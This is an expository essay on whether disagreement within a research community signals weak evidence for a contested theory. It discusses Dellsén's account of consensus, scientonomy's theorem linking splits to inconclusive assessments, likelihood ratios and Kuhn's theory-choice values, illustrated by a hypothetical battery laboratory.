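# Whether splits in a research community show how strong the evidence for a contested theory is

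## What counts as a split in a research community

A research community is a group of people who work on the same questions and judge one another's answers. It splits over a theory when some members take up a new account while others keep the old one or prefer a rival. Observers often reason that if competent people looked at the same results and reached different conclusions, the results must have been inconclusive. Philosophers of science discuss this inference in their work on consensus and disagreement, and scientonomy, a theory of scientific change, derives a version of it as a theorem.

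Dellsén and Baghramian ask in *Disagreement in Science* how people with similar training and background knowledge can disagree about the same data. One possible explanation is that the data leave room for both views, which is why a split can seem to show that the evidence is weak. *Why do scientists disagree?*, a study of how people explain scientific disputes, sorts the possible causes into those that lie in the experts (incompetence, the limits of human judgement, bias, a preference for one research method over another) and those that lie in the world, which may be too complex or too uncertain to settle the matter. A single dispute can have causes of both kinds, so anyone who infers weak evidence from a split alone is in effect assuming that the cause lies in the world.

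### Who relies on the inference

Lay people can take disagreement among scientists as a reason to doubt the science. Scientific American's *What It Means When Scientists Disagree* describes an imaginary politician who asks why anybody should believe scientists when they cannot make up their minds. Research on news readers suggests that this reaction is common. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which readers saw climate science as more uncertain when news stories included disagreement among experts, and less uncertain when the stories put the findings in context. The review finds this pattern fairly general, except that stressing scientific uncertainty about nanotechnology did not meaningfully change readers' wider beliefs about the evidence.

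Readers also respond to who is disagreeing. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with about a hundred participants, who read short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and a second person called it debatable. Participants believed the claim less when the second person was an expert in the relevant subject than when that person's expertise lay elsewhere. Every article contained some disagreement, so the experiments cannot show how much disagreement by itself reduces belief. But they show that people give extra weight to a relevant expert's doubts, as one would expect if they took such doubts to be informative about the evidence.

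The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its authors rate the evidence for each finding separately from the agreement about it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a grid of nine boxes, combining three levels of evidence (limited, medium or robust) with three levels of agreement (low, medium or high). One box is for robust evidence with low agreement, so the scheme allows for disagreement even when the evidence is robust. Confidence in a finding generally rises with both evidence and agreement, so division in a field tends to lower the stated confidence even where authors rate the evidence as robust. The IPCC kept the scheme for its sixth assessment.

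Scientists themselves judge the strength of evidence by disagreement when they decide which theories to rely on. To test one theory, they have to take others for granted as background assumptions. Dellsén observes in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science* that they commonly read widespread disagreement about a theory as a sign that it is not yet settled, and is therefore doubtful as a basis for testing something else. A researcher who judges wrongly may rely on a poorly supported theory, or refuse to rely on one that the evidence already supports well.

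### Consensus, dissent and dissensus

Suppose that a hundred researchers at one large laboratory study why a certain battery loses capacity as it ages. For years they have all accepted the film theory, that most of the loss comes from a film that thickens on one electrode. Then a few of them propose the crack theory, that most of the loss comes from particles that break up in the other electrode. Films and cracks may both occur, but they cannot both cause most of the loss, so the theories are incompatible.

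While all hundred hold the film theory, the laboratory has what Dellsén calls unanimity. If three switch to the crack theory, the laboratory still has a consensus, and the three who disagree with it are in dissent. If the split reaches fifty-one to forty-nine, the film theory has a bare majority but there is no consensus. Dellsén calls this dissensus, meaning widespread disagreement within a sufficiently large group of scientists. Dissent can therefore grow only until there are too many dissenters for a consensus to exist.

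Nobody can say in general how much agreement a consensus requires. Requiring complete agreement would rule out cases that almost everyone calls a consensus, such as the reported 97 per cent agreement that humans are warming the climate, but a simple majority is too little. Dellsén argues that the right threshold between the two depends on the context. The size of the group also matters, since two scientists can disagree but it would be odd to say that they had reached a scientific consensus.

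A head count can also mislead. Suppose only forty-five of the battery researchers accept the film theory, but they run the large projects, referee the papers and train the students, while the others have little say in what the laboratory investigates or publishes. Dellsén thinks it natural, in some ways, to call this a consensus on the film theory, because the theory is entrenched in how the field works. Groups can also reach a common position by procedure. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* recommends a form of joint acceptance in which scientists deliberate and then speak as one, while openly reporting that a minority still disagrees. So to tell whether a community has divided, an observer needs to know what its members do with the theory as well as how many favour it.

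### Belief, acceptance and pursuit

A research community can split over what its members believe, what they accept, or what they work on, and it can split over one of these without splitting over the others.

Belief is private and comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences. A researcher with a credence of 0.7 in the crack theory thinks it 70 per cent likely to be true. Dellsén defines a credence-consensus as a state in which a sufficiently high proportion of the group have credences within a small margin ε of some number c. Suppose fifty of the battery researchers have a credence of 0.55 in the crack theory and the other fifty have a credence of 0.45. A vote on which theory is more likely would split them evenly, even though their opinions hardly differ. With c at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, all of them fall within the margin, so they have a credence-consensus.

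To accept a theory is to treat it as established. Dellsén, following the philosopher L. J. Cohen, describes acceptance as a voluntary policy of treating a theory as true in a given context, which a scientist may adopt while privately thinking the theory unlikely. *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates* (2017), a paper in the scientonomic tradition, defines acceptance for whole communities. On its definition, a community accepts a theory when it takes the theory to be the best available description of its domain. This communal sense matters for splits. The battery laboratory accepts the film theory if its members treat it as the best available answer to why the cells fade. Physicists now treat general relativity in the same way, as the best available account of gravity, whatever private doubts some of them have.

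Pursuit means working on a theory because it is worth developing. In the late 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished whether to pursue a theory from whether to accept it, and the two questions can have different answers. *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates* gives the example of string theories: physicists do not accept any of them, but many consider them worth developing. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher 2022) describes a case from medicine. In 1980, doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, and a well-known study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren nonetheless began to work on the theory that bacteria caused many ulcers, for which they later won the Nobel prize. Fleisher holds that they were right to do so, even though the evidence at the time was against the theory. A theory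 that researchers can test is worth some of their effort, because they will learn something from the test even if the theory fails it.

In the battery laboratory, thirty of the hundred people might spend their days on cracks while all hundred still accept the film theory. A visitor who counted projects would mistake this division of labour for a split. The visitor could also be misled by which theory people use in practice. Engineers still use Ohm's law because it is simpler than Maxwell's equations, and a battery engineer might likewise calculate with the more convenient theory without thinking it the better description.

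### One community or two, and for how long

A research community splits when it divides into two or more communities that accept incompatible theories. Each part of this definition rules out something that looks like a split to outsiders.

A research community can split only if it was one community to begin with. A second battery laboratory, abroad, might never have accepted a theory of ageing without direct images of the mechanism, while the first asks only that a theory predict how fast the cells fade. If the crack theory predicts the fading very well but nobody has yet photographed a crack, the first laboratory may accept it and the second may not, even if each is sure whether the theory meets its own standard. They differ because they never shared a standard. Something close to this happened with atoms. According to Scientific American, by 1900 chemists took atoms for facts of nature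 because chemical theory could hardly do without them, while many physicists wanted direct evidence of a kind they had elsewhere in physics. These physicists were waiting for that evidence. They did not think the existing evidence counted against atoms, and they had not adopted a rival theory that denied atoms. The case is therefore not a split, both because the two groups judged by different criteria and because one of them had suspended judgement.

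It is sometimes hard to tell whether a community was united before it appeared to split. The standard example in scientonomy is European natural philosophy around 1700, when some scholars followed Newton and others followed Descartes. eCampusOntario's *The Laws of Scientific Change*, a textbook chapter on the theory, presents this as a single community splitting. It also acknowledges that Britain and France already accepted different theologies, and that scholars at the time considered theology and natural philosophy part of one body of knowledge. On that view, the British and French communities had already split, and their disagreement over physics only added to their differences.

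Dellsén's definition of dissensus doesn't mention duration, whereas *Dissensus in science as a fact and as a norm* (2013) reserves the word for incompatible theories that co-exist for an extended period. The second definition is more useful here, because whenever a large group changes its mind, some members change before others. Scientists seldom examine all the evidence themselves; they rely on reports from colleagues who have, and those take time to spread. If twenty battery researchers examine new results in January and the rest of their laboratory hears about them over the following year, a survey in June will show a divided laboratory, but the division will reflect little more than how quickly the news spread. The dispute over atoms ended after Einstein worked out how a small visible particle should move if unseen atoms were striking it and Jean Perrin observed the predicted motion.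 The physicist Ernst Mach remained unconvinced, but he was one man dissenting from a consensus that had already formed.

### How strong the evidence is

Judging whether a split reflects weak evidence requires a measure of the evidence's strength that does not depend on how people reacted to it. Fleisher gives the usual rough definition of evidence, which is that a fact is evidence for a theory if it raises the probability that the theory is true. This definition establishes whether a fact supports a theory, but not how strongly. Statisticians measure the strength of support with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

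Suppose the battery researchers X-ray a worn-out cell and see heavy cracking. They would see this 80 per cent of the time if the crack theory is true and 20 per cent of the time if the film theory is true, since cells also crack for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in favour of the crack theory, where a ratio of 1 would favour neither.

The likelihood ratio also determines how far a person's opinion should move, because the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. A researcher who began at even odds, 1 to 1, moves to 4 to 1, a credence of 80 per cent in the crack theory. A colleague who began at 1 to 9 moves to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. They have seen the same image, agree on how strongly it supports the crack theory and have made no mistake, yet they still favour different theories. If a second, independent image gives the same result,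 the combined ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. The first researcher moves to 94 per cent and the colleague to 64 per cent, so both now favour the crack theory.

Whether the laboratory should accept the crack theory is a separate question that depends on its criteria. If it requires a combined ratio of at least 10, two images are clearly enough but one is not. If the second image is too blurred for anyone to tell whether it adds anything, the assessment is inconclusive because it is unclear whether the theory meets the criteria.

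The inference from a split to inconclusive evidence raises three questions. Does a split entail an inconclusive assessment, so that no community could divide over a theory that clearly met or clearly failed its criteria? If not, does a split make inconclusive evidence more probable, and by what likelihood ratio? When is a split uninformative about the evidence because the community would have been just as likely to divide had the evidence been strong?

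## The theorem that a split over one new theory implies an inconclusive assessment

According to a theorem of scientonomy, if a community splits because some members accept a single new theory while the others do not, then the assessment of that theory was inconclusive. Hakob Barseghyan, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Toronto, derived the theorem in *The Laws of Scientific Change* (2015) from a few general laws and accompanying assumptions. Anyone who doubts the theorem therefore has to doubt at least one of these laws or assumptions.

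A group in Toronto formed the Scientonomy Community in 2015 to develop Barseghyan's theory, as Barseghyan, Patton and colleagues recount in *Scientonomy* (2022). The group aims to describe how communities change their theories and methods, not to prescribe how they should. Its members propose changes to the laws in a journal and record the current state of the theory in an online encyclopedia, so the wording of a law can change from one year to the next. According to eCampusOntario's textbook, which is sympathetic to the theory, the wider community of historians, philosophers and sociologists of science pursues it but does not accept it. Many of them doubt that any general theory of scientific change is possible, because earlier attempts failed and because scientific methods have varied so much between periods.

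### The four laws

The laws concern a community's mosaic, which is the set of theories it accepts and methods it employs at a given time. A method here means the criteria a community actually applies when it assesses theories, whether or not anyone has written them down.

Under the law of compatibility, all the elements of a mosaic are compatible with one another at any moment. Compatible theories can still contradict each other logically. Physicists accept both general relativity and quantum mechanics, although the two contradict each other about the singularity inside a black hole. eCampusOntario explains that physicists tolerate this because they regard both theories as approximations and because each deals with a different scale. Mathematicians, who accept only what they can prove, would not tolerate a contradiction between two accepted results. Each community's criteria therefore determine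 which theories it can accept together. The battery laboratory wants a single answer to what causes most of the loss, so it cannot accept both the film theory and the crack theory.

The law of inertia is that a theory or method stays in the mosaic until something replaces it. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from the Newtonian prediction, but physicists kept Newton's theory for about sixty more years, until they accepted general relativity. According to the textbook, the law also implies that a community does not reassess a theory it has accepted, and this matters for the theorem.

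According to the law of method employment, a community comes to employ a method only when the method follows from theories it accepts and other methods it employs. For example, after medical researchers accepted that patients can improve merely because they believe they have received a treatment, they began to expect drug trials to give the control group a dummy pill.

The remaining law is the law of theory acceptance, which scientonomists call the second law. It determines what happens to a new theory once a community has assessed it. The theorem about splits depends on this law more than on any other.

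### The three outcomes of an assessment

In its original form, the second law required only that a theory be assessed by the community's method before entering the mosaic. Patton, Overgaard and Barseghyan (2017) objected in *Reformulating the Second Law* that this does not connect the result of the assessment to what the community does next. Under the original law, a community could find that a theory met all its requirements and still ignore it.

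Their replacement distinguishes three outcomes. If the theory conclusively meets the requirements of the method, the outcome is "satisfied" and the community accepts the theory. If the theory conclusively fails to meet them, the outcome is "not satisfied" and the theory remains unaccepted. If it is unclear whether the theory meets them, the outcome is "inconclusive" and "the theory can be accepted or not accepted".

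If the battery laboratory requires a likelihood ratio of at least 10, two sharp X-ray images give the outcome "satisfied", a single image gives "not satisfied", and a second image too blurred to read gives "inconclusive".

The law makes a prediction for the two clear outcomes but not for an inconclusive one, because a community can only accept a theory or not accept it.

### From the laws to the theorem

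Suppose all hundred members of the laboratory accept the film theory and share one method. The crack theory is the only new theory under assessment.

If the crack theory satisfies the method, the laboratory accepts it. By the law of compatibility, the laboratory cannot keep the film theory as well, so the crack theory replaces it and the laboratory remains one community.

If the crack theory does not satisfy the method, it remains unaccepted. Nothing has replaced the film theory, so by the law of inertia the laboratory keeps it, and there is again one community.

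If the assessment is inconclusive, members of the laboratory are allowed to accept or decline the crack theory. If some accept it while the rest keep the film theory, the laboratory has two mosaics, because no mosaic can contain both theories. This means the laboratory has split.

If the laboratory has split over the crack theory, the assessment was inconclusive, because either of the clear outcomes would have kept the laboratory together.

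The converse does not hold, because after an inconclusive assessment the whole laboratory may accept the crack theory or decline it. Sarwar and Fraser (2018), who extend scientonomy to the question of how communities tell science from non-science, write that unclear results often lead to splits, a historical claim that the laws do not imply. They also suggest that knowing the danger of schism helps physicists, chemists and biologists reach agreement. If so, many inconclusive assessments leave no visible division.

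One step in the derivation goes beyond the wording of the law. The law allows a theory to be accepted or not accepted after an inconclusive assessment, but it does not mention acceptance by some members and not by others. Barseghyan's argument depends on the permission applying to parts of a community separately. Otherwise, the laws would not allow a split over one new theory after any outcome, and the theorem would be true only because no such split could occur.

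According to scientonomy, members of the laboratory can't stay with the film theory just because it met the criteria when the laboratory first accepted it. Even if both theories meet the criteria, the film theory is no longer under assessment. The laboratory is assessing a proposed change to its mosaic, and if the proposal meets the criteria, the change goes ahead. This is a strong claim about how people behave, since it means that researchers who have spent their careers on films will give up the film theory along with everyone else. The law concerns communities, so a lone holdout such as Ernst Mach does not violate it, though half a laboratory holding out against a theory that had clearly met the shared criteria would.

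Historians usually have to reason in reverse, from what a community accepted to how the assessment went. Patton and colleagues therefore proposed sets of inferences from the record of accepted theories to the outcomes, one set for a single contender and one for two. For a single contender, the law implies that if the whole laboratory accepted the crack theory, the outcome was either "satisfied" or "inconclusive". If nobody accepted it, the outcome was either "not satisfied" or "inconclusive". The historian can narrow the outcome to one, "inconclusive", only if the laboratory split. So if the theorem is right, historians can learn more about the assessment from a split than from agreement.

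### Two new theories at once

The theorem applies to splits over a single new theory. When two new theories arrive together, a community can split even though both assessments were conclusive.

Suppose a third group in the laboratory proposes that most of the loss comes from the liquid between the electrodes drying out. This drying theory is incompatible with both the film theory and the crack theory. New measurements favour the crack theory over the film theory by a ratio of 12, and the drying theory over the film theory by a ratio of 15. Both ratios exceed the required 10, and nobody doubts either figure. The laboratory must therefore accept both new theories under the law of theory acceptance, but no mosaic can contain both under the law of compatibility. The laboratory can accept both only by dividing, with some members accepting the crack theory and others the drying theory. Scientonomists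 call this a necessary split, and eCampusOntario counts the division between Newtonians and Cartesians as one.

Neither assessment in this example was inconclusive, so a split does not always imply an inconclusive assessment. The evidence barely separates the two newcomers, since 15 / 12 is only 1.25, but the laboratory's criteria did not require that comparison. If the laboratory had accepted only a theory that clearly beat every available rival, the crack theory and the drying theory could not both have succeeded. A necessary split can therefore happen only in a community whose criteria two incompatible theories can both meet. Around 1700, European scholars applied the criterion that a theory seem intuitive to an experienced person. The textbook describes this criterion as vague, and two rivals can easily meet a vague criterion.

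The necessary split also raises a difficulty about the wording of the law of theory acceptance. After the split, one community accepts the crack theory and the other accepts the drying theory, although both theories met the criteria of both communities. If the law applied to each community separately, both would violate it. The argument works only if the law is satisfied when each successful new theory enters one of the resulting mosaics. But if that were always enough, the theorem about a single new theory would fail. Half of the laboratory could keep the film theory after the crack theory had clearly met the criteria, and the law would still hold because the other half had accepted the crack theory.

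To keep both theorems, scientonomists need a rule that the whole community accepts any theory that satisfies its method, unless some members accept a new rival theory instead. The published wording of the law contains no such exception, and it is not obvious how wide the exception should be.

Each of the two new theories can have any of the three outcomes, which gives nine combinations. The table applies the laws, with this exception, to each combination. The forced split in the first row is an established theorem of scientonomy. The other rows are this report's derivations from the laws, not rulings by scientonomists.

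| Crack theory | Drying theory | What the laws imply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Forced split between the crack and drying theories |
| Satisfied | Not satisfied | No split; all accept the crack theory |
| Not satisfied | Satisfied | No split; all accept the drying theory |
| Not satisfied | Not satisfied | No split; all keep the film theory |
| Inconclusive | Not satisfied | Possible split between the crack and film theories |
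| Not satisfied | Inconclusive | Possible split between the drying and film theories |
| Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Possible split between any two of the theories, or all three |
| Satisfied | Inconclusive | Unsettled; all accept the crack theory, or some accept the drying theory instead |
| Inconclusive | Satisfied | Unsettled; all accept the drying theory, or some accept the crack theory instead |

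Under the laws, a split must occur in one combination, cannot occur in three and may occur in three. The other two are unsettled because the exception can be read in two ways. Suppose the crack theory has clearly met the criteria and the drying theory's result is unclear. The laboratory must accept the crack theory and may accept the drying theory, but no member can accept both. If members may decline a successful theory only in favor of a rival that has also clearly met the criteria, nobody may accept the drying theory and the laboratory cannot split. If a rival with an unclear result is enough, the laboratory can split.

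However scientonomists settle that point, a split after two new theories means that either both theories satisfied the method or at least one assessment was inconclusive. An observer can often tell more by checking whether one side has kept the old theory. Suppose some members still accept the film theory while others have moved to the crack theory. If the crack theory had clearly met the criteria, nobody would have kept the film theory, since it isn't one of the new theories. If the crack theory had clearly failed, nobody would have accepted it. Its assessment was therefore inconclusive, whatever happened to the drying theory. The same reasoning works for any number of new theories. The observer needs to know whether the split is between an old theory and a new one or between two new ones.

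A forced split also requires both newcomers to meet the criteria before the community has accepted either. Suppose the crack theory meets the criteria in January and replaces the film theory, and the laboratory assesses the drying theory in June. By then the crack theory is the accepted one and the drying theory is the only newcomer. If the drying theory meets the criteria, it replaces the crack theory, and the laboratory does not split.

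The laws do not determine which members end up on which side of a split. eCampusOntario suspects that sociocultural factors play a part, and mentions the rivalry between France and Britain as one possible factor.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation starts with one community that has one mosaic. Two communities would assess the crack theory separately, and different results would not be a split.

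The members must also share a method, and an observer can easily be wrong about whether they do. Patton and colleagues count a method as employed only if its requirements are what the community actually expects. Suppose a laboratory's handbook requires "strong evidence", but half of the members are content with good predictions and the other half expect a photograph of a crack. The laboratory then has two methods in the scientonomic sense, even though everyone has the same handbook.

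The theorem also assumes that the assessment is complete. Sarwar and Fraser point out that the outcome of an assessment is logically separate from its effect, and that time may pass between them. Their examples concern whether communities regarded something as scientific. The assessment of astrology seems to have taken a few centuries, while the Human Genome Project won approval quickly. The theorem applies only to the state of a community after its members have learned of the results and acted on them.

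Finally, the assessment alone must determine what members accept. Suppose a ministry that funds half of the laboratory forbids any work that assumes the crack theory. The researchers it funds may go on teaching and publishing the film theory even if the crack theory has clearly met their criteria. A defender of the law could reply that these researchers have in fact accepted the crack theory and are only complying in public, or that agreement with the ministry has become one of their criteria, in which case the laboratory no longer shares a method. Either reply would save the law, but an observer who did not know about the ministry would still see a split between the two theories and wrongly conclude that the assessment had been inconclusive.

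Barseghyan has left open whether a community can also split because it comes to employ two incompatible methods, a question connected to the assumption of a shared method. The argument for the necessary split does not carry over to methods. A community must accept a theory that satisfies its method, so two incompatible theories that both satisfy it split the community. Under the law of method employment, a community employs only methods that follow from what it already accepts and employs, but it need not employ every method that follows. If two incompatible methods both followed from the same mosaic, the community could employ just one of them.

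That law does not clearly prevent some members from employing one of the methods and the rest from employing the other. If this can happen, a community could split over its criteria first and over a theory only later, with each side reaching a conclusive result by its own criteria. An outsider who noticed only the disagreement about the theory would date the split too late and wrongly infer that the assessment had been inconclusive.

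The historical record may not show whether the split or the difference in methods came first. By the law of method employment, a community's methods depend partly on the theories it accepts, so two groups that accept different theories can also come to use different methods. Suppose the laboratory splits over the crack theory after an inconclusive assessment. The members who accept the theory may later learn that opening a cell can itself cause cracks, and begin to demand images of sealed cells. A historian who studied both groups ten years later would find that they differed in theory and method, and could mistake the difference in methods for the cause of the split.

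### The charge that the second law is a tautology

Critics can object that the law of theory acceptance is true by definition. If a community's method is whatever criteria it actually applies, then saying that a theory satisfied the method may just be another way of saying that the community accepted it. The law would then amount to saying that communities accept the theories they accept. The theorem would be equally empty, since no split could count against it.

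Patton and colleagues reply that the reformulated law is not a tautology because it forbids things that could conceivably happen. It forbids a community from accepting a theory that clearly failed the method of the time, or from leaving unaccepted one that satisfied it. Sarwar and Fraser apply the same test to their own law about which theories a community regards as scientific, and list four combinations of outcome and status that the law forbids. They think the original second law failed this test because it followed from the definition of a method.

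The reply shows that the law has content if an assessment's outcome and a theory's acceptance are different facts. To test the law, historians must also be able to find out the outcome without looking at what the community accepted. They can sometimes do this by studying earlier decisions. Suppose the battery laboratory had, for twenty years, accepted every new theory whose evidence reached a ratio of 10 and turned down every theory that fell short. If the crack theory then reached 16 and half the laboratory refused it, that would be evidence against the law.

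A defender could still say that the assessment must have been inconclusive, perhaps because some members had an expectation they had never needed to state. This is hard to rule out, because the law is consistent with any response to an inconclusive assessment. A defender who may classify awkward cases as inconclusive after the fact can therefore reconcile the law with any split. This makes the law hardest to test in the cases the theorem covers.

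A partial remedy would be to find signs of an inconclusive assessment other than the split itself, such as referees describing a result as unclear in their reports, or researchers jointly deciding to repeat an experiment. Sarwar and Fraser, discussing assessments of whether a theory is scientific, expect that historians may find good indicators of conclusive assessments but have trouble finding indicators of inconclusive ones. They also list as an open question whether a lack of agreement counts in favour of an inconclusive outcome. If scientonomists answered yes and had no other indicator, they would be reasoning in a circle, using splits to identify inconclusive assessments and then citing those assessments as support for the theorem.

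The definition of "inconclusive" has a related ambiguity. An outcome is inconclusive when "it is unclear whether or not the requirements" are met, but the definition does not specify to whom it must be unclear. Suppose fifty members of the laboratory are certain that the crack theory meets the shared criteria and the other fifty are certain that it does not. No member finds the matter unclear, so if "unclear" describes the members' states of mind, this case fits none of the three outcomes and the theorem does not cover it. If "unclear" also covers a community whose members are sure of opposite answers, the outcome is inconclusive and the theorem holds, but only because disagreement about the result counts as inconclusiveness. The split is then no sign that anyone found the evidence hard to judge.

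## Inconclusive by a community's standards and weak in itself

Even if the theorem is sound, it supports only the conclusion that it was unclear whether the theory met the community's criteria. But people who infer weak evidence from a split are concerned with how much the evidence favours one theory over its rival. The likelihood ratio measures this and does not depend on anyone's criteria. If the battery laboratory raised its required ratio from 10 to 1,000, a crack theory with a ratio of 16 would go from "satisfied" to "not satisfied", although nobody had learned anything new about batteries.

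### Weak evidence that passes, strong evidence that does not

A community with a lax standard can accept a theory on poor evidence. eCampusOntario illustrates this with an invented sleeping drug. Researchers give the drug to people with insomnia, many sleep better, and the community accepts that the drug works. Suppose researchers would see this much improvement 90 per cent of the time if the drug worked and 60 per cent of the time if it did not, because patients also improve for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, which would raise a credence of 50 per cent to 60 per cent. But nobody in the community has thought of the other reasons yet, so the drug clearly meets the community's criteria and there is no split.

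In the textbook's story, the community later learns about these other influences and tightens its standards, until even the researchers running a trial are not allowed to know who received the drug. The original result would fail the new standards, but it was already weak before they changed.

Real fields have probably accepted weak results in much the same way. Dellsén notes that critics question the reliability of work in social psychology and cancer research because other scientists could not replicate many of the results. If a field had accepted such a result without dispute, an observer looking for splits would have seen no sign that the evidence was weak.

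Under a strict standard, by contrast, strong evidence can be inconclusive. Suppose the battery laboratory requires a ratio of 1,000, and its measurements put the ratio for the crack theory between 500 and 2,000. Nobody can tell whether the theory meets the requirement, so the assessment is inconclusive and the laboratory may split. Yet even a ratio of 500 would raise someone's credence from 50 per cent to 99.8 per cent. An outsider who inferred from the split that the evidence was weak would be badly mistaken.

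### Different thresholds and different starting points

Suppose instead that new measurements favour the crack theory by a ratio of 20. Everyone in the laboratory agrees on this figure and began at even odds, so they all now give the crack theory a probability of 20/21, or about 0.95. Some members accept a theory once its probability reaches 0.90, while others wait for 0.99. The first group adopts the crack theory and the second keeps the film theory, although both read the evidence the same way.

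Members of the 0.99 group now think the film theory is probably false. They can still keep it as their official answer, because accepting a theory is a policy and does not require believing it. If they suspended judgement instead, as many physicists did over atoms, the laboratory's members would disagree about the crack theory but would not have split in the strict sense.

Whether the theorem applies here depends on whether the laboratory shares one standard. If each group has its own fixed threshold, the laboratory has two methods. The crack theory satisfies one and fails the other, so neither assessment is inconclusive and the theorem does not apply. If the whole laboratory requires a theory to be "highly probable", and it is unclear whether 0.95 is high enough, the assessment is inconclusive and the theorem applies. The evidence is equally strong either way.

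Thresholds can differ for good reasons. Suppose a researcher thinks that wrongly accepting a theory would be nine times as bad as wrongly declining it. She does better to accept the theory once it is more than nine times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 0.90. An engineer who would have to rebuild a factory might say ninety-nine times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.99. They disagree about how bad a mistake would be, and measurements of a battery can't settle that disagreement.

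Researchers can also start with different credences. One who has seen many crack theories fail might begin at 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. A ratio of 20 raises her odds to 20 to 19, a credence of about 0.51. She agrees that the new evidence is strong but now thinks the two theories about equally likely. The table gives the ratio that each kind of researcher would need.

| Starting credence in the crack theory | Credence after a ratio of 20 | Ratio needed to reach 0.90 | Ratio needed to reach 0.99 |
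|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 171 | 1,881 |

If the laboratory contains all four kinds of researcher, they will disagree about whether to accept the crack theory at every ratio from 9 up to 1,881. A visitor who knew only that the laboratory was divided could not tell whether the evidence was modest or overwhelming.

But a little more evidence can sometimes end a split. For the researchers who began at even odds, another independent result with a ratio of 5 would bring the combined ratio to 100. Their credence would then pass 0.99, and the more cautious group would accept the crack theory too.

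### Kuhn's five shared values

The examples so far reduce a community's standard to one number. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that scientists judge theories in several respects at once. *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (Kuhn, 1977) lists five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. An accurate theory agrees with observation. A consistent theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories. A theory has scope if it explains more than the facts that prompted it, and it is fruitful if it leads researchers to new phenomena or to unnoticed connections between known ones. Kuhn holds that these and similar values give scientists a shared basis for choosing between theories.

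Scientists who share the values can still choose differently, partly because each value is imprecise, so people can disagree about which theory is more accurate or simpler. Kuhn's example is the dispute in eighteenth-century chemistry over phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. The phlogiston theory and its rival, the oxygen theory, were each more accurate about different things. The oxygen theory accounted better for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, but the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do.

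The values can also conflict. Sun-centred astronomy explained the broad pattern of planetary motions more simply than Earth-centred astronomy did, but fitted less well with the physics of the time. Scientists therefore had reason to prefer different systems, depending on whether they ranked simplicity or consistency higher.

Suppose everyone in the battery laboratory rates the crack theory 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for simplicity, and the film theory 6 for accuracy and 9 for simplicity. A researcher who puts 70 per cent of the weight on accuracy and the rest on simplicity gets totals of 7.8 for the crack theory and 6.9 for the film theory. A colleague who puts 40 per cent on accuracy gets 6.6 and 7.8, so the two choose different theories even though they agree on how accurate and how simple each one is.

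If simplicity does not make a theory more likely to be true, the two researchers may also agree on how probable each theory is. Their split would then reflect what they want from a theory. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* challenges this by objecting to Kuhn's use of the word "values". People can legitimately hold opposite values, but when they disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong. If simpler theories tend to be true more often, how much weight simplicity deserves is partly a factual question, and at least one of the two researchers has misjudged it.

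Even a community whose members all treat the values in the same way can fail to reach a verdict. Suppose the laboratory ranks three theories by three values:

- by accuracy, the crack theory comes first, the drying theory next and the film theory last;
- by simplicity, the order is drying, film, crack;
- by scope, the order is film, crack, drying.

The crack theory beats the drying theory on two of the three values, the drying theory beats the film theory on two, and the film theory beats the crack theory on two. Counting values therefore produces no winner, although nobody doubts any of the rankings. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a general version of this problem. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to science, and concluded that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can combine the separate rankings into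 an overall one. Numerical scores like those in the previous example can solve this because they record how far apart the theories are as well as their order, but the laboratory then has to agree on the scores and weights. A community can thus find an assessment inconclusive because of how its criteria combine, however good its measurements are.

In *The Laws of Scientific Change*, Barseghyan replies to Kuhn that none of his examples was really inconclusive. He thinks Kuhn judged the old theories by Kuhn's own five values, while the results were clear by the methods that communities used at the time. The textbook's account of Galileo fits this reply. In it, Galileo's sun-centred theory failed the method of his time, which required a theory to seem intuitive to an experienced person. The outcome was therefore "not satisfied", even if the contest looks close by Kuhn's values.

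Barseghyan is right that a historian should use the criteria people actually applied. But his reply raises a problem for his own theorem. According to Dellsén, Kuhn stressed in his early work on the Copernican revolution how long astronomers kept disagreeing as evidence accumulated. If every assessment was conclusive, under the theorem there was never a split over sun-centred astronomy alone. Barseghyan would have to say that its supporters were a few dissenters, or that they were pursuing the theory without accepting it. Either could be true, but historians would have to show it from what astronomers taught and published, not from the theorem.

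### How agreement returns

If scientists weigh shared values differently, it is hard to explain why they ever agree. Pirozelli points out in *The structure of scientific controversies* that Kuhn therefore needs one explanation for why an individual scientist chooses a theory and another for why a whole community comes to agree on it. The theory's merits explain the individual's choice, but they cannot explain the community's agreement, because scientists disagree about what those merits are.

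Larry Laudan made this point against Kuhn in 1984. Kuhn held that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of central theories, definitions, methods and model solutions. During a scientific revolution two or more paradigms compete, and Kuhn claimed that their supporters have no common standards for settling the dispute. Laudan asked why anyone would then come to see the rival paradigm as better. As Dellsén summarises the criticism, Kuhn's account implies that agreement should return very slowly or never, but it often returns quickly.

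The dispute over atoms suggests how agreement can return without anyone changing their standards. The physicists obtained the direct evidence they had wanted all along, and both groups then had reason by their own standards to accept atoms. As Scientific American points out, the physicists had not come to care more about chemistry. The two battery researchers who weigh accuracy and simplicity differently could come to agree in the same way. If later work made the crack theory as simple as the film theory, it would score 9 on both values and win as long as accuracy had any weight.

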